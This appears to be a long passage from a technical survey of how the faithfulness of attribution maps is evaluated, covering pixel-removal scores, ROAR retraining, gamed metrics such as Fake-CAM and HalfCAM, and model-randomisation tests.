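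Rong and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, removing pixels either most relevant first (MoRF) or least relevant first (LeRF). When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed value, the two orders ranked the methods almost independently, with a rank correlation of 0.01. With the ROAD filling, the correlation was 0.58. They also checked whether retraining the model on the filled-in images changed the rankings, as it should if those images were very unlike the original model's training data. With the ROAD filling, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 for MoRF and 0.94 for LeRF, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for a fixed value. ROAD therefore skips retraining, and took under 1 percent of the time that evaluation with retraining took.

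This is good evidence that the fixed filling caused much of the disagreement. It doesn't prove that the new rankings are correct, because the two removal orders could share a bias. For example, when a map picks out isolated pixels, filling them in from their neighbours restores them almost perfectly, so removing them destroys little information. The two orders also shouldn't agree completely, since one method may be better at finding important pixels and another at finding unimportant ones.

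F-Fidelity, which Zheng, Shirani and colleagues proposed in 2024, adapts the model instead of the filling. It fine-tunes the model on randomly masked inputs, so that it is used to missing pixels. The test then removes a random subset of the pixels that a map selects, keeping the amount within the range used in fine-tuning. Because the fine-tuning masks are random, the model can't learn anything from them about the map under test. However, the score describes a fine-tuned copy of the model, which may not rely on exactly the same evidence as the original.

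### Scores that use only the order of pixels

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels, and Gomez and colleagues showed how much this leaves out. They took a map of a bird and sharpened it in several steps without changing the order of its values. The four resulting maps ranged from a broad glow to a small spot, but all had identical deletion and insertion scores. A person would draw different conclusions from them about how much of the bird mattered.

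Gomez and colleagues proposed correlating a map's value for each region with the change in confidence when the test removes or restores that region. On a ResNet-50, six kinds of map had correlations between 0.31 and 0.57 for removal, but between −0.12 and −0.04 for restoration. A region's brightness was therefore almost unrelated to how much the region helped when added to a blurred image. Gomez and colleagues did not count the low values as failures, noting that none of the methods had been designed with this property in mind. But readers tend to assume that a region twice as bright is twice as important.

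Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, built the map's values into the score itself. Their magnitude-aligned score (MAS) starts from the ordinary insertion test, with the confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Let $R_k$ be the rescaled confidence after restoring the top $k$ of $N$ groups of pixels, and $D_k$ the share of the map's total absolute value that those groups contain:

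$$D_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}|M_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|M_i|}, \qquad \mathrm{MAS}_{\text{ins}} = \mathrm{area}(R) - \mathrm{area}\big(|R - D|\big)$$

If the top tenth of the pixels holds 60 percent of the map's total attribution, restoring them should bring back 60 percent of the confidence. Any gap between the attribution and confidence curves counts as a penalty. The deletion version adds this penalty to the score instead of subtracting it, because a lower deletion score is better.

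Take the photograph with four regions that contribute 0.45, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 to the confidence. Four maps that all rank the regions correctly score as follows:

| Values in the map | Rescaled insertion | Penalty | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 25, 15, 5 (exact) | 0.681 | 0 | 0.681 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.681 | 0.056 | 0.625 |
| 28, 26, 24, 22 (nearly flat) | 0.681 | 0.156 | 0.525 |
| 94, 3, 2, 1 (one bright spot) | 0.681 | 0.169 | 0.511 |

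Plain insertion can't distinguish these maps, but MAS correctly ranks the exact one first and penalizes both the nearly flat map and the bright spot.

The argument for MAS is weaker in the example that Walker and colleagues use to motivate it. For a photograph of a warplane, a variant of Integrated Gradients had an insertion score of 0.992 and Guided Backpropagation had 0.975. After penalties of 0.183 and 0.067, respectively, the scores were 0.809 and 0.908, which put Guided Backpropagation ahead. They treat this as the correct result because the Guided Backpropagation map is sharper and less noisy. But that sharpness comes mostly from the photograph, and the specks in the other map may be accurate, so the higher score doesn't show that the Guided Backpropagation map is more faithful.

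MAS also assumes that the contributions of the regions add up. In the photograph with two identical boats, either of which is enough for full confidence, a map that rates the boats equally gets an insertion MAS of 0.50. A map that gives everything to one boat gets a higher score, 0.75, even though the other boat is equally important, because restoring the first boat brings back all of the confidence.

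### Fake-CAM and average drop

Average drop does use the map's values, but it is easy to game. Fake-CAM, the uninformative method from *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, by Samuele Poppi and colleagues, works like this:

1. Fake-CAM ignores the model and produces a map with the value 1 everywhere except in the top-left corner, where it is 0.
2. Multiplying the photograph by this map leaves everything unchanged except for one small dark corner.
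3. The model's confidence stays almost the same, because the object is rarely in that corner. If it goes from 0.900 to 0.899, the drop is 0.1 percent, which is nearly perfect.
4. On some photographs, the dark corner happens to raise confidence by a tiny amount. Increase in confidence counts any rise, however small, so Fake-CAM gets credit on nearly half of the images.

These percentages are for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on the ImageNet validation set. Score-CAM works like Grad-CAM but weights each grid by how much the model's confidence rises when it receives only the part of the image the grid highlights.

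| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Increase in confidence (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 8.82 | 36.60 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 |

Fake-CAM had the lowest average drop on all six networks that Poppi and colleagues tested, though Score-CAM increased confidence more often than Fake-CAM on two of them. Fake-CAM scores poorly on deletion for every network, because almost all its values are tied and its ranking depends on how the software breaks ties. Insertion is less reliable for detecting Fake-CAM, which beats Grad-CAM on that metric for VGG-16.

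Poppi and colleagues repaired average drop by combining it with two other measures. Complexity is the average value of the map, so a map that highlights everything has a complexity of 1. Coherency is the correlation between the original map and a new one made from the masked image. Their combined score, ADCC, is a harmonic mean:

$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{average drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

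ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero if any of its parts is. Fake-CAM has almost perfect coherency and average drop, but its complexity is nearly 1, the worst possible value. Its ADCC was therefore only 0.01 percent, while real methods mostly scored between 70 and 80 percent.

This fix works only against maps that highlight everything. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) introduces HalfCAM, a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Multiplying a photograph by this map dims it evenly, which has little effect on classifiers. If coherency is 1 and dimming reduces confidence by 10 percent, the ADCC is $3/(1 + 2 + 1.11) = 0.73$, about as high as a real method's. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's average drop and ADCC scores were comparable with those of real methods.

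ROAD gave HalfCAM a low score, so Domeniconi and colleagues replaced average drop with ROAD in the formula. Their version of ROAD subtracts the confidence under MoRF from the confidence under LeRF, then averages the differences measured after removing 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the pixels. A nearly constant map doesn't rank pixels usefully, so confidence is about the same under both orders and the difference is small. Domeniconi and colleagues also tested the scores on artificial images with known right answers, and average drop had the weakest relationship with those answers.

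Researchers have been slow to stop using the old metrics. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) acknowledges that Fake-CAM gets nearly perfect scores for average drop, increase in confidence and coherency, but still uses increase in confidence and ADCC among its main metrics.

### Controlling how much information remains

Maps often leave different amounts of the input visible, and Fake-CAM is an extreme case of this problem. Poppi and colleagues found that, for ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ maps were twice as bright on average as Grad-CAM maps (44 percent against 22) and had a much smaller average drop (12.8 percent against 33.0). Some of that advantage must come from showing the model more of the photograph.

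The opposite happened in a study of sign language. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs and scored its maps on 200 test images:

| Score | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.211 |
| Insertion | 0.888 | 0.774 | 0.605 |
| Average drop | 53.71% | 97.40% | not reported |
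| Increase in confidence | 7.50% | 0.50% | not reported |

Here the Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little more. Ahmed and Syfullah concluded that the sharper Grad-CAM++ maps are less faithful because they leave out part of the hand, and the network uses evidence from all of it.

Deletion and insertion support this conclusion, since Grad-CAM scores best on both. But they show that Grad-CAM++ is far better than a random ranking, which is hard to reconcile with an average drop of 97.40 percent. The difference in masking probably explains most of the discrepancy. Deletion and insertion replaced missing pixels with a blurred copy of the image, while average drop multiplied the image by the map, leaving a few bright fingers on a nearly black background. A network trained on complete photographs could easily fail on such an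 image even if the fingers were the main evidence.

Schinagl and colleagues show that the choice of background can change scores considerably. Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA), one of the methods they tested, had an average drop of 59.8 percent with a black background and 36.2 percent with a blurred one, for the same maps and vision transformer. Grad-CAM improved less, from 90.2 to 76.4 percent, so changing the background doesn't fix every poor score. The sign-language maps would need a similar comparison, ideally with random maps of the same brightness as a baseline. Until someone runs it, the 97.40 percent is weak evidence against Grad-CAM++, and the gaps in deletion and insertion are better evidence of its faults.

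*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) corrects this kind of unfairness for language models. It starts from two existing scores, both computed by removing tokens at random with probabilities that depend on the map. The map gives token $i$ a value $s_i$ between 0 and 1. In Soft-NS, which measures sufficiency, each token is kept with probability $s_i$. In Soft-NC, which measures comprehensiveness, each token is removed with that probability. Removing a token means setting its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, to zero.

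Both scores then measure how far the model's predictions for the next token have moved, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If $H_0$ is the distance when every token is zero,

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

Higher scores are better on both Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Both metrics are flawed because the average of the values $s_i$ is also the expected share of tokens that Soft-NS keeps and Soft-NC removes. If a map gives every token a high value, Soft-NS keeps more text and Soft-NC removes more, so the map tends to score well on both, whether or not it identifies the right tokens.

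Huang and Chan fix the expected share at a target $\pi$ by raising every value to a power $\alpha$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one map gives four tokens the values 0.81, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.36, and another gives them 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. Both maps rank the tokens identically, but Soft-NS keeps about two tokens on average for the first and 2.8 for the second. If $\pi$ is 0.505, the first map needs no change. The second needs $\alpha = 2$, which squares its values and makes it identical to the first, so both get the same score. Repeating the test for values of $\pi$ from 0 to 1 gives a curve, and the area under it is the final score.

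The correction discards some of the information that MAS is meant to use. If one map is sharper than another only because its values are the other's raised to a higher power, the two maps get the same corrected scores. The correction makes comparisons fairer, but the altered text still contains zeros that never occur in normal input.

Huang and Chan applied the corrected scores to the language models Llama and Mistral. Their method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with the model's attention weights. It did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. So a method can find a broad set of tokens that the model depends on without finding the smallest set sufficient for its prediction.

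### Training on the score

If deletion and insertion measure faithfulness, the obvious way to make a faithful map is to optimise them. Schinagl and colleagues do this with AHA, a separate network that learns to draw attribution maps for a fixed classifier. Training minimises the deletion score minus the insertion score.

Sorting provides no useful gradient for training, because a tiny change in a pixel's value either leaves the order unchanged or changes it abruptly. AHA therefore uses a smooth approximation in which a region can be partly in the top $k$. During training, it also ranks grid squares instead of single pixels, and keeps changing the grid's size and position. Schinagl and colleagues explain that ranking single pixels would let the network exploit fine patterns that disrupt the classifier. The resulting map could get an excellent deletion score by marking the classifier's weak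 spots rather than the evidence for its prediction.

The test compared AHA with MDA, which optimises its maps for each image separately, and with TIS and ViT-CX, which don't optimise the scores. It used 5,000 photographs that the classifier recognised with high confidence. In this table, MAS is the insertion version minus the deletion version, and higher is better in every column.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | MAS | ROAD |
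|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.174 | 0.463 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.230 | 0.543 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.471 | 0.555 |

AHA's lead over TIS shrinks from 0.151 on the score it was optimising to 0.012 on ROAD. MDA beats TIS by 0.059 on insertion minus deletion but trails it by 0.045 on ROAD. Much of the gain from optimisation seems specific to the kind of removal used in training, although AHA still ranks first on ROAD. MDA's high MAS is less surprising, since MDA optimises the size of the values as well as their order.

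Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, took a similar approach with their method, Ra-NEM. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, its insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. It scored highest on three of the networks but came fifth on VGG-16, 0.139 behind RISE. Optimising a score in training evidently doesn't guarantee the best score on new images.

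Møller and colleagues defend using the score as a training target. During training, Ra-NEM switches between three fillings for the removed pixels and varies the amount removed at random, so it can't specialise in one version of the test. It also did well on a related measure, the smallest share of the image that must be removed to change the predicted class. On ResNet-50, that share was 16.8 percent for Ra-NEM and 24.2 percent for RISE. These are sensible precautions, but the second measure also removes pixels in order and sets them to zero, so it is close to the training objective. The filling also still matters a lot. On ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, Ra-NEM led RISE by 0.199 when removed pixels were set to zero and by only 0.063 when they were blurred.

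Even after a map has been optimised for the metric, a high score still shows that removing those pixels in that way lowers the model's confidence, but it is weaker evidence about the model's reasoning on the intact photograph. The evidence is stronger if the map also scores well with a filling that wasn't used in its training, so AHA's ROAD score is more informative than its much larger lead on deletion and insertion.

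Even a perfect optimiser cannot always produce one ranking that contains the best set of pixels at every size. Such a ranking exists only if each best set includes all the smaller ones, which Møller and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for many models. They also point out that the values in a Ra-NEM map convey only the order of the pixels. The training objective does not make them measure how important each pixel is, although the map's bright and dim areas look like such measurements.

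Another risk comes from reusing a trained explainer on a changed model. Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier on photographs in which every picture of sunglasses had a small white circle added, and the classifier learned to rely on the circle. AHA, trained on the original classifier, highlighted the usual features of the class and missed the circle. Its maps shifted to the circle only after several more optimisation steps on each image, using the new classifier's responses.

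## Retraining the model after removal

Researchers can address the out-of-distribution problem by filling in the missing pixels more carefully, or by training a new model on the damaged images so that they match its training data. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced, deletes the highest-rated pixels from every image in a dataset, trains a new model on what remains and measures its accuracy. If the maps gave the highest ratings to the pixels that matter, the new model has little left to learn from, so lower accuracy means a better score for the maps.

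### How ROAR works

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Make an attribution map for every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
3. In each image, replace the highest-rated 10 percent of the pixels with the average colour.
4. Train a new classifier of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
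6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 after removing 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, and train several times at each level, because accuracy varies a little between runs.

Retraining tests evaluate an attribution method on a whole dataset. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) points out in its review of evaluation methods that such tests don't directly assess the explanation of any one prediction.

Hooker and colleagues justified retraining with an experiment on ImageNet, in which they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each photograph. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68 percent accuracy to 0.5 percent. A new ResNet-50, trained on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.53 percent. So at most about 13 of the 76 points lost by the first network came from missing information, and the rest came from the images being unlike those it was trained on.

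Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that blacking out patches of ImageNet photographs often made a ResNet-50 predict "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", apparently in response to the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. In a removal test, LIME maps made for that network did no better than random maps or maps made for a different network. Training the network with half of the patches removed at random made its predictions much more stable.

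For vision transformers, Jain and colleagues found retraining unnecessary. A transformer can skip the removed patches, so nothing has to replace them. The case for ROAR is therefore strongest for convolutional networks like the one Hooker and colleagues used.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 rankings on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds), removing the top pixels in some tests and keeping only the top pixels in others. They trained five networks on each of the 540 altered datasets, for a total of 2,700. Sarpong and Commey still regard ROAR as one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for unfamiliar inputs, but they note that the computation it requires has limited it to small-scale use.

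### The original results

The table gives accuracy on Birdsnap after 90 percent of the pixels were removed. The network reached 66.65 percent on intact photographs. Accuracy fell to 38.12 percent when the removed pixels were random and to 44.33 percent when a Sobel edge detector chose them.

| Base method | Single map | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 56.08 | 65.02 | 12.40 | 9.23 |
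| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 64.54 | 14.93 | 16.43 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 59.76 | 47.71 | 5.21 | 5.20 |

Lower is better, so all three single maps did worse than both baselines. The same was true on ImageNet, with smaller gaps: 63.53 percent for random pixels, 65.94 for the edge detector, 66.75 for gradients, 68.20 for Integrated Gradients and 70.38 for Guided Backpropagation. Hooker and colleagues describe the base methods as worse than random at every removal level, but in their full results Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than random pixels on all three datasets when only 10 percent of the image was removed.

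On Birdsnap, SmoothGrad made gradient maps and Integrated Gradients score worse on this test, although people often prefer its maps because averaging makes them look less noisy. When the 90 percent of each photograph that smoothed gradients rated highest was deleted, the new network's accuracy fell by less than two points. Smoothing improved Guided Backpropagation, but it still scored worse than randomly chosen pixels.

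SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than every other method on all three datasets. On ImageNet, their gradient versions lowered accuracy to 11.09 and 10.41 percent. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image. They left explaining the improvement to future research.

Other researchers have reproduced the poor results. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap, training three times at each removal level. Gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did badly, while Grad-CAM, which was not in the original comparison, did well. So the measurements seem reliable, and the disagreement is about how to interpret them.

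### Positive and negative values

ROAR ranks pixels by their signed values, so a pixel with a large negative value falls to the bottom and stays in the image. This is a strange choice for a gradient map, because a pixel can matter a great deal whether its gradient is positive or negative.

Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of sign by squaring each value before ranking, which orders pixels by magnitude regardless of sign. With this change alone, all three base methods did slightly better than a random ranking. The most quoted finding, that popular methods do worse than random, therefore depends on how the test treats negative values. Squaring alone doesn't explain the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

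Their tests of keeping pixels give a further clue. These figures are for smoothed gradients on Birdsnap, where the lowest-rated tenth is what remains after ROAR removes the other 90 percent:

| Part of the photograph left visible | Accuracy of the retrained network |
|---|---|
| Highest-rated tenth | 64.64 |
| Lowest-rated tenth | 65.02 |
| Random tenth | 37.24 |
| Everything | 66.65 |

The pixels at either end of the ranking were almost as good as the full photograph. An uninformative map would have scored about 37 percent at both ends. The most likely explanation is that the useful pixels had large positive or negative values, while the unimportant background stayed near zero. If so, smoothed gradients did find useful pixels, but they scored badly on ROAR because many of those pixels were at the bottom of the ranking. This is an inference from the two figures, and the new network may also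 have learned something from the outlines of the removed areas.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call this the sign issue and prove that removal can make the remaining negative pixels more informative than before. Suppose a dataset has equally many photographs of two bird species, and a red patch appears in 80 percent of the photographs of the first and 40 percent of those of the second. A photograph with a red patch then has a two-thirds probability of showing the first species. A reasonable map gives the patch a positive value in photographs of the first species and a negative value in photographs of the second. ROAR deletes the patch from the first group and leaves it in the second, so in the new dataset a red patch identifies the second species with certainty.

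Cai and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 and found that the network reached 79.54 percent accuracy with only the lowest-rated tenth of the pixels and 83.86 percent with only the highest-rated tenth, compared with 63.34 percent for a random tenth. The same maps therefore look worse than random when the test removes the top-rated pixels, but much better than random when it keeps them.

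They conclude that keeping pixels is the better test, partly because it ranks Integrated Gradients first, as that method's theory predicts. This is a weak reason, because the test is meant to check whether the theory holds in practice. Their own results on Swin, a vision transformer, also show that the method can do poorly despite its theory. For Swin they used a test that takes less computation, retraining only the network's last layer. With a tenth of each ImageNet photograph kept, Integrated Gradients reached 9.92 percent accuracy, barely above the 8.01 percent for random pixels, while a smoothed version reached 42.92 percent.

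### A different model

A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a retrained network, while the maps describe the original one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the pixels were unimportant or other pixels contained the same information. By this reasoning, a good ROAR result is stronger evidence than a bad one.

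A faithful map for the classifier that recognised boats by the water around them would highlight the water, but it could score poorly on ROAR. ROAR would delete the water from every photograph and train a new classifier, which would learn to recognise hulls and sails, so accuracy would hardly fall. Maps that outlined the boats might well score better, even though the original classifier relied on the water.

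A similar problem may affect the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR. Each example has 16 features, but only the first four contain information about the label:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The hidden number $z$ determines the label, and $a$ is zero except in its first four places. $\eta$ is a disturbance that affects all 16 features in proportions given by $d$, and $\epsilon$ is separate noise in each feature. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the features in the worst order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until those 12 features, 75 percent of the total, had been removed. They took this as proof that ROAR gives the right answer.

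The formula also allows another interpretation. The 12 features contain nothing about $z$, but they reveal $\eta$, and a linear model can use them to subtract the disturbance from the other four. The original model almost certainly does this, because that is the best linear solution, so removing the 12 features lowers its accuracy. A retrained model can do without them, since four features are enough to separate $z$ from $\eta$. In that case, ROAR correctly identifies the features the task requires but misidentifies the ones the original model used.

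Redundancy is a problem even when both models use the same kind of evidence. If several parts of an image carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Photographs are clearly redundant in this way, since a random tenth of the pixels was enough for 63.53 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing several removal levels and looking for a sudden drop. They also warn against using ROAR for models that ignore some of their inputs, such as decision stumps, which use a single feature. For such a model, a random ranking can score better than a perfect one. They consider ROAR safe for deep networks because every input can contribute to the prediction. Cai and colleagues are less confident, because nothing in training guarantees that a network will use all the relevant features.

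The retrained network can also learn from the outlines of the holes. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) raised this concern, and Rong and colleagues later showed how much it can matter by retraining networks on CIFAR-10 to compare Integrated Gradients with its three smoothed variants. The SmoothGrad variant ranked last of the four when the holes were filled with a fixed colour, but first when they were filled using ROAD's method.

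*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids the leak differently, by using masks that don't depend on the image, its class or the attribution method. Such masks can't reveal the class, and the same kind of mask appears in both training and testing.

### The advantage of blurry maps

A map's smoothness also affects its ROAR result, because deleting scattered pixels leaves most of a photograph recognisable, while deleting the same number in one block can remove a bird's entire head.

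Khakzar and colleagues suspected this effect in 2019. Their method, PruneGrad, computes the gradient after switching off the neurons that contribute little to a prediction, and produces grainy maps. These maps scored well, but only a coarser version, computed at an inner layer and enlarged, beat Grad-CAM. They suggested that grainy maps leave parts of important features visible, while smooth maps cover those features completely.

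Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) tested the idea directly in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. Their method, InputIBA, looks for the input information needed for a prediction and produces finely detailed maps. On CIFAR-10, it scored slightly worse than Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations, a method that searches for a smooth mask that preserves the prediction. The difference disappeared after they smoothed the finished InputIBA maps, without using the network again.

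Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured the effect of shape on its own, without any attribution maps. They worked with CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, and deleted either random pixels or one randomly placed rectangle of the same total area. These are the accuracies after retraining, in percent:

| Share of the image removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
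|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 30% | 72.7 | 43.8 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 70% | 67.7 | 17.1 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

Neither choice depends on the network, but at 90 percent removal the rectangle looks like an excellent explanation. A random map is therefore a fair baseline only for maps that are about equally scattered.

Song and colleagues then blurred a range of maps, including some model-independent baselines, and repeated ROAR on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN, a set of digit photographs. A light Gaussian blur improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that replaces each value with the largest one nearby improved it in 74. The same two filters improved the ROAD result in 78 and 76 comparisons, so ROAD's more careful filling does not remove the bias. The exceptions included many of the Grad-CAM results, probably because those maps are already smooth.

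These counts ignore the size of each improvement, and some were small. Still, the overall relationship is strong. Song and colleagues measured roughness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values in a map. Before any blurring, roughness accounted for between 82 and 95 percent of the variation in ROAR accuracy among methods, depending on the dataset and removal level. This correlation doesn't prove that smoothness caused the better scores, because the smoother methods might also be more faithful. The rectangles and the blurring experiments are better evidence that it did.

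### The data-processing argument

Song and colleagues also explain in general terms why the improvement from blurring can't come from extra knowledge of the network. Their argument uses mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $X$ be the image, $A$ the original map, $\tilde{A}$ the blurred map, and $Z$ the model together with the attribution method. Blurring uses only the map, so a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, gives

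$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

For a given image, the blurred map can't contain more information about the model than the original did.

They then construct a case in which processing a map destroys all of its information about the model and still improves its ROAR score. The input has two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each an independent coin flip, and the label is $X_1$. There are two equally likely models, and ROAR removes the higher-rated feature.

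1. The map for model 1 is $(2, 1)$. ROAR removes $X_1$, so the retrained model can only guess, with 50 percent accuracy.
2. The map for model 2 is $(1, 2)$. ROAR removes $X_2$ and leaves the label in plain view, so accuracy is 100 percent.
3. The average over the two models is 75 percent.
4. Now replace every map $(A_1, A_2)$ with $(A_1 + A_2,\; A_1 + A_2 - 0.5)$. Both maps become $(3, 2.5)$.
5. ROAR removes $X_1$ in both cases, and accuracy is always 50 percent.

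Average accuracy after retraining falls from 75 to 50 percent, which is a better ROAR score, even though the new map is identical for both models and so can't show which one made the prediction. The example is contrived, since the processing happens to favour the feature that contains the label. It proves that a map can score better on ROAR without being more informative, but not that this happens often.

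The argument also doesn't distinguish information from faithfulness. Multiplying a map by −1 preserves all of its information but reverses its ranking of the pixels. Blurring might also change the ranking, making it more accurate by averaging out noise, without adding any information. The inequality alone therefore can't show that a map should score no better after blurring. The evidence from the random rectangles doesn't have this weakness, because a rectangle placed without using the network can't be a faithful explanation of it.

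### How much of the original ranking the bias could explain

Hooker and colleagues did not test random blocks, so the size of the bias in their results can only be inferred. A rough estimate is each accuracy divided by the accuracy after removing the same number of random pixels from the same dataset. In the table, a lower percentage means more damage relative to removing random pixels.

| Share removed | Random rectangle, CUB-200 | SmoothGrad-Squared gradient, Birdsnap | SmoothGrad-Squared Guided Backpropagation, Birdsnap |
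|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 71% | 65% |
| 30% | 60% | 70% | 43% |
| 50% | 40% | 65% | 32% |
| 70% | 25% | 55% | 22% |
| 90% | 9% | 33% | 14% |

When only a tenth of the photograph was removed, both attribution methods did clearly more damage than a random rectangle. This suggests that they do locate the birds, since a small rectangle in a random place often misses them. From 30 percent onwards, the gradient version did less damage than a rectangle. The Guided Backpropagation version did more damage than a rectangle until 70 percent, but by a shrinking margin. Shape alone could therefore account for much of the advantage at high removal levels, where the original results look most dramatic.

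The comparison is only approximate. The two bird datasets differ, and Song and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while Hooker and colleagues started from random weights. The pixels that SmoothGrad-Squared selects are also less compact than a solid rectangle, so its maps probably get only part of the benefit.

The ImageNet tests that kept pixels instead of removing them fit this interpretation. When Hooker and colleagues kept only the highest-rated tenth of pixels, accuracy was 63.25 percent for SmoothGrad-Squared gradients, about the same as the 63.60 percent for random pixels. Plain gradients reached 67.63 percent, Integrated Gradients 70.38 and Guided Backpropagation 71.03. This is almost the reverse of the methods' order in the removal test. Keeping pixels probably favours scattered maps, just as removing them favours smooth ones, because scattered pixels preserve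 a rough outline of the whole picture while a compact group preserves only one part. Hooker and colleagues dismissed the keeping test because it separated the methods poorly, but the reversal is a reason to report both tests.

Negative values and visible outlines are more likely than a lack of smoothness to explain why the base methods did worse than random. Random pixels are about as scattered as pixels can be, so scatter alone should give a map roughly the same score as random pixels. SmoothGrad also usually makes gradient maps smoother, yet it made their ROAR results on Birdsnap worse. With the signs removed, the base methods still beat random pixels only slightly. Redundancy may explain this small margin, since no scattered selection of pixels can remove much information from a photograph. The bias toward smooth maps doesn't explain much of it, because the base methods' maps and random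 pixels are both scattered.

Song and colleagues recommend reporting each method's total variation next to its ROAR score. A random map blurred to the same smoothness as the map under test would be a more direct control. Any advantage over that baseline would have to come from the location of the tested map's highest values.

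## Randomising the model's weights or labels

Pixel removal and retraining both alter the images. Adebayo and colleagues instead altered the model and checked whether the attribution maps changed. If a method gives much the same map for a trained classifier and for one with random weights, the map can't show what the classifier learned. An edge detector is the extreme case because it doesn't use the model at all. The test doesn't need a correct map for comparison or a way to fill in missing pixels.

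### The two tests

The weight test goes as follows:

1. Train a classifier and make a map for one image and one class.
2. Replace the weights in the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers.
3. Make a new map for the same image and class, and measure how similar it is to the original.
4. Scramble the next layer down as well, and continue until every layer has random weights.

Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomisation. In a variant, they scrambled one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else, to find out which layers a map depends on. They scrambled Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in 17 blocks. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

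The label test trains a second network of the same design on the same images, but with the labels shuffled. Large networks can memorise such labels, and Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs until they got over 95 percent of the training examples right, although they did no better than guessing on new images. A map that depends on the relationship between images and labels should differ between the two networks. For example, if a map of a CT scan stayed the same after training on random diagnoses, it could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

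### Measuring the similarity of two maps

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity:

- Signed rank correlation: rank the pixels from the most negative value to the most positive, and compare the two rankings.
- Absolute rank correlation: drop the minus signs, then rank and compare in the same way.
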